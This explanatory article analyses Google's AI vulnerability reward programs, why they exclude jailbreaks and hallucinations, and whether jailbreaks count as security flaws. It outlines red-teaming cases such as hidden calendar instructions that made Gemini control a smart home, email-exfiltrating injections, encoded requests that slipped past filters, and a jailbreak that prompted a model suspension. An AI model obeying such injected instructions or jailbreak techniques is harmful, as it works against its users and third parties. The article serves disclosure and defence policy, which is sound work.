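# Why Google's AI bug bounty does not pay for jailbreaks, hallucinations or harmful content

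## What does Google's AI bug bounty pay for, and what does it exclude?

Google pays outside researchers who find ways to attack the users of its AI products or the systems behind them. It does not pay people who get a model to produce forbidden, false or harmful text in their own session. It asks them to report such text with the product's rating and reporting buttons.

A bug bounty, which Google calls a vulnerability reward program or VRP, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws in its products. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. It publishes rules on which products and flaws qualify, and a researcher who finds such a flaw sends in a report showing that the attack works. Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is valid and how serious it is. A panel sets the payment, and reports outside the scope earn nothing. Google's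 *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allow researchers to target only their own accounts and give the panel full discretion over the final amount.

These AI products run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. Gemini is Google's best-known model. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override what the application's makers intended, as when a shopper gets a store's support chatbot to ignore its script. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and they make the model act against its user's interests.

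Both kinds of injection exploit the same weakness, but the user is the attacker in a direct injection and the victim in an indirect one. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes a real indirect case from August 2025. Researchers hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the calendar's owner asked Gemini to summarize it, the assistant could open windows or switch off lights in the owner's home. The researchers told Google about the attack before they showed it in public.

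### The criteria of October 2023

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find flaws in AI systems. Google acted on this by expanding its existing bounty program for abuse risks, the Abuse VRP. Abuse risks are product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone misuses them, without anyone breaching a security barrier. In Google's example, a technique for getting large numbers of fake reviews past Google Maps' defenses qualifies, but a report that one business has fake ratings does not.

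Google (2023) published its criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October, drawing on the work of its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. For most kinds of attack that qualify for payment, the criteria also list a similar kind that does not.

| Kind of attack | Google pays for | Google does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks: inputs that push a model away from what the application's makers intended | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects victims; extraction of an application's hidden starting instructions, if these contain sensitive information | Violative, misleading or false content that people generate in their own session, including jailbreaks and hallucinations |
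| Training data extraction: recovering, word for word, examples from which the model learned | Items that leak sensitive, non-public information | Public or non-sensitive items |
| Manipulating models: covertly changing how a model behaves | Hidden triggers ("backdoors") in a model that Google owns and operates; tampering with training data to steer the output in a victim's session. Both count only where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | No separate entry |
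| Adversarial perturbation: inputs that produce a consistent but highly unexpected output | Reliably fooling a security control in a way that an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no convincing attack scenario and no feasible path to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or details of a model that is not confidential |
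| Anything else | Behavior that clearly meets the program's general tests for a security or abuse issue | Harmful uses that other tools already allow; issues that Google already knows about; output that appears to be under copyright |

The exclusion in the top row matters most for jailbreaks. Google does not pay for "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and says its generative AI products already have a dedicated channel for reporting such content issues. The exclusion applies however bad the content is. It covers a jailbreak that produces dangerous technical advice as well as one that produces an insulting poem, as long as only the person who asked receives the answer.

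The bottom row is slightly at odds with the own-session exclusion. That row excludes harmful answers that are "already available online", so a researcher might infer that a jailbreak producing something not available online would qualify. That inference is probably wrong, because the own-session exclusion has no such exception.

Elsewhere in the table, whether a technique earns a reward depends on what it achieves. Google pays someone who recovers a passage of training text if the passage is private and sensitive, but not if it was publicly available. Under the entries on manipulated models, even a successful backdoor in one of Google's own models qualifies only when the model's output alters a victim's account or data. An attacker who only made the model produce false output for other people would not qualify.

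On the day the criteria appeared, two Google vice presidents, Richardson and Hansen (2023), described the program's purpose more broadly in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. They wrote that generative AI raises concerns that traditional digital security does not, such as unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucinations. They expected the expanded bounty to encourage research on both AI safety and security. But the criteria excluded hallucinations by name, so someone who read only their post could easily have misunderstood what Google would pay for.

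Google set payments using the Abuse VRP's grid, in which the panel scores an attack on its impact and probability. Google offered up to $13,337 for a report that scored high on both, and only a credit in the program's hall of fame for one that scored low on both. The probability score was lower if the attacker first needed something hard to get, such as access to the victim's device, or if the victim was likely to notice the attack.

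### The separate program of October 2025

The Abuse VRP rules still had the same AI table in March 2025, but researchers had trouble applying it. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two security engineering managers at Google, conceding that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and into their own program, the AI VRP. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presented the new program as a single set of rules and reward tables. It repeated that content-based safety concerns should be reported through in-product feedback, which captures details that Google's safety teams need.

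The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary login flaw on a page that hosts a chatbot presumably falls outside it. Google also excludes direct prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues (behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended). In a passage TechRadar quotes, the managers still ask people to "continue to report content-based issues", but through the product rather than the VRP.

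Payable reports fall into eight categories, which Google labels S1, S2 and A1 to A6. Where the 2023 table grouped attacks mostly by technique, these categories mostly go by what the attacker achieves:

- **S1, rogue actions:** the attack changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact.
- **S2, sensitive data exfiltration:** the attack leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval.
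- **A1 to A6, abuse issues:** these are phishing enablement, model theft, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, lesser kinds of data exfiltration, unauthorized use of server-side features, and persistent denial of service, which keeps a product from working.

Some categories have further conditions. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, a phishing flaw qualifies only if it lets an attacker plant web code that persists on a Google-branded site and reaches other users, with no warning that the content is user-generated. The result must also be convincing.

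The reward also depends on the product, and Google sorts products into three tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier covers AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The "other" tier covers most of the remaining AI integrations in Google products.

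The top base reward is $20,000, for rogue actions in a flagship product. The same attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000. Sensitive data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier, according to SecurityWeek. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000.

Lesser categories pay much less, with phishing enablement and model theft earning up to $5,000 each, according to McDade (2025), *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The reward for model theft is surprisingly low, given that Google said in 2023 that protecting its models was a high priority. A researcher can earn up to four times as much for tampering with a Gmail user's account as for extracting a confidential model.

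Google gives examples of bugs in the top two categories. In one, an indirect prompt injection causes Google Home, the company's smart-home system, to unlock a door. In another, an injection makes the model summarize all of a person's email and send the summary to the attacker's account. Both appear in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

### How press reports misstate the scope

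Those examples contradict a claim in several news reports about the launch. SecurityWeek reported that "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues" were outside the program, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote much the same. Both omitted the word "direct". Google excludes direct prompt injections, which users type into their own session, but it pays for indirect ones that harm a victim, and these can earn the program's highest reward.

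heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* correctly explains that making the AI hallucinate does not qualify, but an injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account does. Anyone who relied on the shorter version, which omits this distinction, might report a serious attack on Gmail users through a feedback button and receive no reward.

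The highest base reward is $20,000, and only bonuses bring it to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine also opened its report with "base rewards of up to $30,000", though it explains the difference further down.

### What Google has paid so far

By the launch in October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Google's invitation-only hacking event on AI products in Tokyo in April 2025 led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to the company's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

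These two figures can't safely be added because they may overlap: the event took place before Google announced the $430,000, so that total may include the event's rewards. Later figures don't settle whether it does. For 2025, heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $890,000 for AI flaws, including $390,000 through the new AI VRP. That leaves about $500,000 paid outside the new program in 2025 alone, more than the $430,000 Google had reported for the two years up to October. Google may have left some of the Tokyo rewards out of the earlier total, or counted by different dates. The split is also uncertain, since TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the new program's share at $350,000.

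AI is a small part of Google's bounty spending on any of these counts. The $890,000 is about 5% of the $17.1 million the company paid across all its programs in 2025. Researchers earned over $3.7 million for flaws in the Chrome browser alone, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

Google's 2026 bounty changes mainly affected programs other than the AI VRP. It revised the Chrome and Android bounties, and SecurityWeek noted that individual payouts might drop as AI tools produced a surge of reports. On 1 October 2026, Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google encouraged researchers to take their work to its other programs. The AI VRP stayed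 open and handles flaws in open-source code closely linked to Google's AI products.

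## Why does Google send these reports to in-product feedback, and do its reasons hold?

Google's staff have given four reasons for the policy. They say that a bounty is the wrong format for content issues and that the feedback buttons collect better data. They also say that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that jailbreaks may be impossible to fix completely.

Together, these reasons make a good case against paying for hallucinations or occasional offensive answers. They are much less convincing for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

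### Quick rewards and slow repairs

When Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett announced the AI VRP in October 2025, they argued that content issues are a poor fit for the program's format. In a passage SecurityWeek quotes, they wrote that the program is meant to bring security and abuse problems directly to Google and to offer "timely, valuable rewards" for them. Fixing content issues takes long-term work across several disciplines and depends on trends in many reports, which is hard to combine with paying one person promptly for one report.

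This is persuasive for hallucinations. One report can prove that a bug leaks a user's email, and an engineer can then look for the faulty code. But if Gemini gets the date of a battle wrong, one report can't show how often the model makes such mistakes or what in its training caused them. The model may get the date right on the next try, because it chooses its words partly at random. According to a University of Edinburgh study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, Meta excludes some AI issues because they "cannot consistently be reproduced" (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*).

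Paying for reports of false answers would also bring in a huge number of them, because anyone can find a false answer in a few minutes. Google already judges about 90% of the submissions to its vulnerability form invalid, according to its *Welcome to Bug Hunter University*.

A report of a universal jailbreak is much easier to assess, because a reviewer can try the method it describes on a list of forbidden requests and count how many the model answers. The repair may not be slow either. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) notes that companies seem to patch new jailbreaks about as quickly as they appear. They can do this without retraining the model, by filtering out dangerous prompts before they reach it. If a repair does take months, Google could still pay as soon as its staff confirm that the method works.

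Google also uses its bounty to study trends. Two of its employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, presented the program at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026 in a talk titled *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. They wrote in the abstract that the program helps security teams understand emerging risks and attack patterns. If individual reports of prompt injection can do that, individual reports of jailbreaks probably can too.

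### What the feedback button records

Kotsovinos and Flynn, two Google vice presidents, made the argument about data on the day the AI VRP launched. In-product feedback captures details such as the user's context and the model version, and they wrote that Google's safety teams need these to diagnose the model's behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

These details matter because a prompt that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, and an answer can depend on what the user typed earlier in the conversation. Someone who pastes a single answer into a web form could easily leave out the model version and the earlier messages, while a button inside the product can attach them automatically.

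But this argument is about how to collect reports and has little to do with whether to pay for them. Google could ask researchers to press the button and then quote a reference number in a bounty claim. Bounty hunters are also used to supplying details, because Google tells them that it can triage reports faster when they include clear steps for reproducing the problem.

Kotsovinos and Flynn didn't say how many feedback reports Google receives, how many a person reads, or how often one leads to a change in a model. Without these figures, outsiders have to judge the feedback channel by trying it.

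Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, did so. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. They found two ways to report a problem inside the product:

- **The thumbs-down button.** The user rates a response and can choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Google doesn't acknowledge the report, and the user can't track what happens to it.
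- **The legal form.** The user explains why the content is unlawful in their country. A notice on the form warns that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

Neither lets the user describe the method behind a jailbreak, as opposed to a particular response. This is a serious gap, because the method is what a safety team would most want to know. The gap may be smaller if the button sends Google the conversation along with the rating, since staff could then see the prompt that worked. But they would still have to notice that report among all the complaints about rude or mistaken answers, then work out the general technique from one example.

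The trial shows that people who report a jailbreak hear nothing back, but not that Google ignores their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't describe reporting a working jailbreak and later checking whether it still worked. Google doesn't appear to have publicly answered their criticism.

*Critical Security Vulnerability in Gemini Models Allowing Complete Bypass of Restrictions*, an undated post on Google Cloud's community forum, describes a similar experience. The poster reported a jailbreak through Google's bug-hunting site. Google replied that the issue might fall outside the Abuse VRP and recommended product feedback. The poster then sent a detailed report through Gemini's feedback tools and had heard nothing back when they wrote the post. This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it probably dates from before the AI VRP began.

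The best-documented case of an unanswered report involves SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which also excludes model issues from its bounty and asks people to email them to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

A separate channel for content issues is reasonable in itself. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies create dedicated ways to report safety problems, and at least track the trends and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm. They don't ask companies to add content issues to their bounties. Google has a separate channel, but it has given outsiders little sign that it tracks trends or shares data.

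### Legal risk

Researchers may also lose some legal protection when a bounty excludes their work. Many companies that invite reports of flaws offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the rules. Testing a model for jailbreaks means trying to make it produce harmful content, which AI companies' usage policies forbid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that safe harbor may not clearly cover this work if a company excludes jailbreaks from its security program. Some researchers may then decide it is safer not to tell anyone about the jailbreaks they find.

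It is hard to say how great this risk is in Google's case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about the industry as a whole, and they cite no case of Google suing or banning someone for reporting a jailbreak. But an unclear rule can deter people even if the company never enforces it. Google could remove the doubt without paying anyone by stating that its safe harbor covers good-faith jailbreak research. Anthropic already runs an unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of one of its models. Anyone can submit to it, and researchers can publish their findings once they and the company agree on the timing.

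Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge reports at all, because a written record that it knew about a danger could help someone suing it to prove negligence. A bounty report with a severity rating would presumably be stronger evidence than a thumbs-down. Companies would be unlikely to state this motive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that fear of lawsuits shaped Google's policy, so it is speculation in Google's case.

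### Harm outside the session

Piao and colleagues quote Google's other two reasons but don't identify the page they come from. Both quotations were already in the September 2025 version of their study, so Google wrote them before it launched the AI VRP. One reason is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", which matches the wording of the 2023 criteria.

This is true of most jailbreaks, and it matters because no other user sees the answer and nobody's account is at risk. But people can use what they learn outside the session. If a jailbroken model helps someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used Gemini. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They don't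 say which models these groups used.

The harm a jailbreak adds depends on what the person could have found without it. Google allowed for this in 2023, when it excluded from its bounty harmful uses that other tools already make possible. The exclusion makes sense when a jailbroken answer repeats a public web page, but it applies to fewer cases as models get better at helping with problems that a search engine can't solve.

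Google also pays for some flaws that don't affect another user's session. Model theft, for example, harms Google itself. Another such flaw could let someone flood Google Maps with fake reviews using only their own accounts, which would harm people who trust the reviews.

A universal jailbreak is quite similar to that fake-review technique, because both are repeatable ways around a defense that exists partly to protect other people. The main difference is that fake reviews mislead people on Google's own site, while a jailbreak hurts others only if its user acts on the answer. That is a good reason to score a jailbreak lower on probability, as Google's panel already does for attacks that depend on something unlikely. It doesn't justify scoring every jailbreak at zero, however dangerous the answers.

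### Can anyone fix jailbreaks?

Google's remaining reason is that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao et al.). People can phrase a request in endless ways, so a company that blocks one jailbreak can expect others to work.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) provides mathematical support for part of this. The paper is about filters, separate programs that check a prompt before the model sees it. A filter has to use less computing power than the model it protects. If it were just as powerful, the company could use the filter in place of the model, but would then need a way to make the filter safe.

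Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number *x* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*, the product of two large prime numbers. The result unlocks the message. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help.

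Suppose the model has time to do all *t* squarings and the filter doesn't. An attacker could lock a forbidden request inside a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The filter would let it through, and the model would solve the puzzle and answer the request. Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of malicious prompts for which this works. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones, if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

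Much simpler tricks have worked against real filters. In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues hid forbidden requests in a simple code. According to Quanta Magazine, the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the requests, but the models decoded them and gave the forbidden answers.

Quanta's claim that protections will "always" have holes goes further than the theorem. Ball and colleagues proved that there are models no fast filter can protect, and they concede that the model they constructed may behave in contrived ways. They have a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognize, since they note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

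The theorem also covers only defenses outside the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn want to use feedback reports for safety training, which changes the model itself. So the theorem gives Google a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but it doesn't show that training must fail too.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about fixing jailbreaks. They dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term effort, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They don't say how large such a class is, or how long attackers take to get around the block. They and Ball and colleagues could both be right, because a company might block one class after another without ever blocking them all.

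Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many jailbreaks each report helps Google block. In an invented example, attackers can choose from 10,000 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find. If a report helps Google block only the jailbreak it describes, it removes 0.01% of them, and the reward is probably wasted. If it helps Google block a class of 500, it removes 5%, and 20 such reports on separate classes would remove them all. Real jailbreaks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that even a huge supply of jailbreaks doesn't make every report worthless.

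Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, just by combining simple techniques that were already public. This suggests that the supply of jailbreaks is large, which supports Google's premise. But the research apparently didn't find as many in the other two, which suggests that some developers' defenses work better than others'.

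Google doesn't demand a complete fix in its other bounties. It pays millions of dollars a year for Chrome flaws, though nobody expects researchers to find them all. It also pays for indirect prompt injections, although they exploit the same weakness as direct ones. Google even described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" when writing about its Abuse VRP, which exists to pay for some of those risks. Piao and colleagues, who took that phrase for their title, nevertheless treat it as a reason for leaving content issues out of a bounty.

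OpenAI has argued, much like Google, that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But it runs a bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

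## When is a flaw in an AI system a security vulnerability?

Traditionally, a flaw is a security vulnerability if it lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system against the wishes of whoever has the right to control it. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means only people with permission can change the data or the software. Availability means the system keeps working for the people who rely on it.

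Whether a flaw is a security vulnerability depends on permission as much as damage. Someone who deletes their own files loses data, but they were allowed to delete them, so nobody has attacked them. A spreadsheet that rounds a number wrongly has a bug, but the bug is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to get something they have no right to.

Most AI flaws are easy to classify this way. A hallucination isn't a vulnerability, but a hidden instruction that leaks a user's mail exploits one. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the user gets past the company's barrier but doesn't access anyone else's data.

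### Two views of AI flaws

Piao and colleagues describe two views of the problem. In one, AI flaws are different in kind from ordinary software bugs. Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, so an engineer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A language model follows statistical rules learned from data, so there is no such line to correct. If that difference matters, companies need separate rules for AI reports, and perhaps separate staff. Piao and colleagues offer what they call a "provocative simplification", in which software engineers receive the traditional bug reports and data scientists receive the AI ones and may have to retrain a model to fix the flaw.

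In the other view, only the outcome matters. An attacker can steal customer data by typing database commands into a badly built website's search box, a technique called SQL injection, or by feeding instructions to a language model. The customers lose the same data either way, so the company should treat both flaws as vulnerabilities.

On this second view, AI is new mainly in that people expect companies to prevent more kinds of harm. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting abusive or false text. The comparison is good when a model only polishes what the user wrote, but weaker when the model supplies dangerous knowledge the user didn't have.

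Google mostly follows the outcome view, since it judges a prompt injection by what the injection does to a victim.

### One assistant, four failures

Imagine an assistant that answers questions, reads its user's email and screens attachments for malware (malicious software). It could fail in four ways:

| What happens | Whom it can harm | Whose permission someone exceeds | Does Google pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
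| (a) The user jailbreaks the assistant and gets a forbidden answer | Usually nobody, but possibly strangers if the user acts on the answer | The company's | No |
| (b) The assistant states a falsehood | The user, if they rely on it | Nobody's | No |
| (c) The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email and sends the user's mail to a stranger | The user and the people who wrote to them | The user's | Yes |
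| (d) The assistant labels a malicious attachment as safe | The user | The user's, if an attacker caused the error; otherwise nobody's | Only if an attacker can reliably cause the error and exploit it |

A false answer about a drug dose could hurt the user far more than a leaked shopping receipt. Google excludes the false answer because nobody attacked the user, and a bounty program is designed to find attacks. The table therefore doesn't rank the failures by how much damage they do.

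The malware row follows Google's 2023 criteria and shows that whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on an attacker's control. None of the eight categories in the 2025 program clearly covers this failure, although malware that got through and then changed the user's account might count as a rogue action.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The user does exceed someone's permission, because the company built the model to refuse, but it isn't obvious which of the three properties the user has broken. A jailbreak leaves integrity intact if integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the software, since the next user gets exactly the same model. This definition is more useful than a broader one in which a system must always behave as its owner intends, because then even coaxing a rude poem out of a chatbot would be a breach. Under the narrower definition, most jailbreaks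 are not security vulnerabilities, which is consistent with Google's decision not to pay for them.

### What other companies accept

Google's line is also a common one. Piao and colleagues took a list of 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner and looked for each company's policy on reporting flaws. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, and only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws at all. They then counted how often the policies listed each type of flaw as in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

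| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (doing what one has no permission to do) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accept flaws they define by the security property at stake, and they disagree more about flaws they define by a technique or by the content of an answer. Piao and colleagues see this as support for the outcome view. The pattern partly follows from the definitions, though, because "unauthorized access to data" already includes the harm, while "prompt injection" covers both a serious theft and a harmless prank.

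The numbers are small, so a few companies could change the overall pattern by rewriting their policies. The row on harmful output is also hard to interpret because it includes "insecure" output, which could mean text that a web browser runs as code, a traditional security flaw. Some of the ten acceptances may therefore have nothing to do with offensive or dangerous content.

The most common reason companies gave for their exclusions was a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight cited. Asana, which makes project-management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven said the supposed attack was expected behavior, and the travel site Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five mentioned results they couldn't reproduce, four mentioned low risk, and only two said they couldn't patch the problem.

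Companies mostly excluded these flaws because they saw no effect on security, a reason that follows from the traditional test. Google's argument that jailbreaks may never be fully fixed is unusual among the stated reasons. It is also less relevant to the definition of a vulnerability, since a flaw that nobody can fix may still expose people's data.

Piao and colleagues collected these policies up to August 2025, before Google launched the AI VRP. They already placed Google among nine "active supporters", the companies that encouraged AI reports and gave the clearest guidance on them. Google kept its exclusions for jailbreaks and hallucinations in the new program, so its classification would probably be the same today. Other companies may have changed their policies since then.

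The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation made up 15%. Piao and colleagues write that most public incidents concern content safety, though these figures total only 41%. By their count, only about 5% of vendors accept such issues as vulnerabilities.

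That is a large gap, but the database relies heavily on news stories and public submissions. A chatbot's racist answer can easily become news, while a company may fix a security flaw without any journalist hearing about it. The figures do show that content problems cause a lot of visible trouble and that each company needs someone to deal with them. That doesn't make them security vulnerabilities, because a problem can be common and harmful without anyone exceeding their permissions.

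### Is a universal jailbreak an abuse technique?

Google already pays for some flaws that fail the traditional test for a security vulnerability. Its abuse rules distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, from abuse risks, where a useful feature should usually stay on but needs protection against misuse at scale.

One of Google's examples is an app that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends use it. If the app doesn't limit the number of lookups, a spammer can upload a huge list of contacts and build a database of the app's users. The app allows each lookup, and the harm comes from the volume.

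Google rewards reports of a technique for faking Maps reviews, but not reports of a single business with fake ratings. Under the same rule, a single forbidden answer would not qualify, because it shows that something went wrong but not how to make it happen again. A universal jailbreak would qualify, because it is a technique. It also seems to fit Google's general description of a qualifying abuse flaw, which is a design or implementation issue that "could lead to significant harm".

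This is an argument by analogy. Google excludes jailbreaks by name, universal or not, so it would not pay a researcher who relied on the analogy. But the analogy does suggest that the exclusion needs a better justification than the absence of a broken security barrier.

Google could answer that jailbreaks and abuse risks have different victims. Its definition of an abuse risk covers damage "to a user or platform", and its panel scores impact by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by how many users are at risk. These criteria don't obviously cover a stranger poisoned by someone who got help from a jailbroken model.

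That difference is real and probably explains the policy better than the idea of a "content issue" does. But it is a choice about whose injuries count. That choice makes sense for a program meant to protect Google's customers, and much less sense if the aim is to reduce the harm Google's products can do.

The analogy with review fraud is also imperfect because volume is a poor guide to how much harm a jailbreak does. Google can often make review fraud harmless by limiting its volume, since five fake reviews do little damage. But one accurate answer about a weapon could contribute to many deaths, while a thousand insulting poems may harm nobody. A rule for jailbreaks would have to account for what the user gains from the answers, as well as how often the method works.

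Cost matters too, because Google's panel scores an attack partly on its probability. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

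A price under $300 would hardly reduce the chance that someone could carry out the jailbreak, but it is little guide to how many people would use the answers to hurt anyone. "Held" also doesn't mean unbreakable, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated an alleged jailbreak as a matter of national security. The AI company Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through its Project Glasswing program.

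Three days later, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, tied the decision to lift the controls to several commitments by Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks.

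Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government's order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic said this wasn't dangerous. In its tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests from programmers.

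Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and outsiders have little evidence to check its account against. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

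The episode is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak is a vulnerability in the technical sense, but much better evidence that a jailbreak can have serious consequences. A company lost the use of its best public model for more than two weeks because of a technique that produced what Google would call a content issue and, as far as anyone has said, exposed no other user's account or data.

The way Anthropic released the models also makes the traditional test harder to apply. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved partners. Someone who removed all of those safeguards would gain access that Anthropic had denied them, which is very close to an authorization flaw. Companies in the Edinburgh study accepted authorization flaws eight times and never excluded them. According to Anthropic, the Amazon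 technique fell far short of removing all the safeguards and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

A jailbreak is less like a breach of access control when the company wants nobody to have the answer. For example, no customer is meant to get instructions for making a nerve agent, so a jailbreak that produces them breaks a rule about what the product should do rather than about which users may do it. But as companies sell more powerful versions only to approved customers, more jailbreaks will look like ordinary breaches of access control.

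### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Getting past a safeguard is a poor measure of danger, because Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only these probably harmless requests, and Anthropic classifies the Amazon technique as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

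Anthropic turned this idea into a draft scale in early July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
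- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
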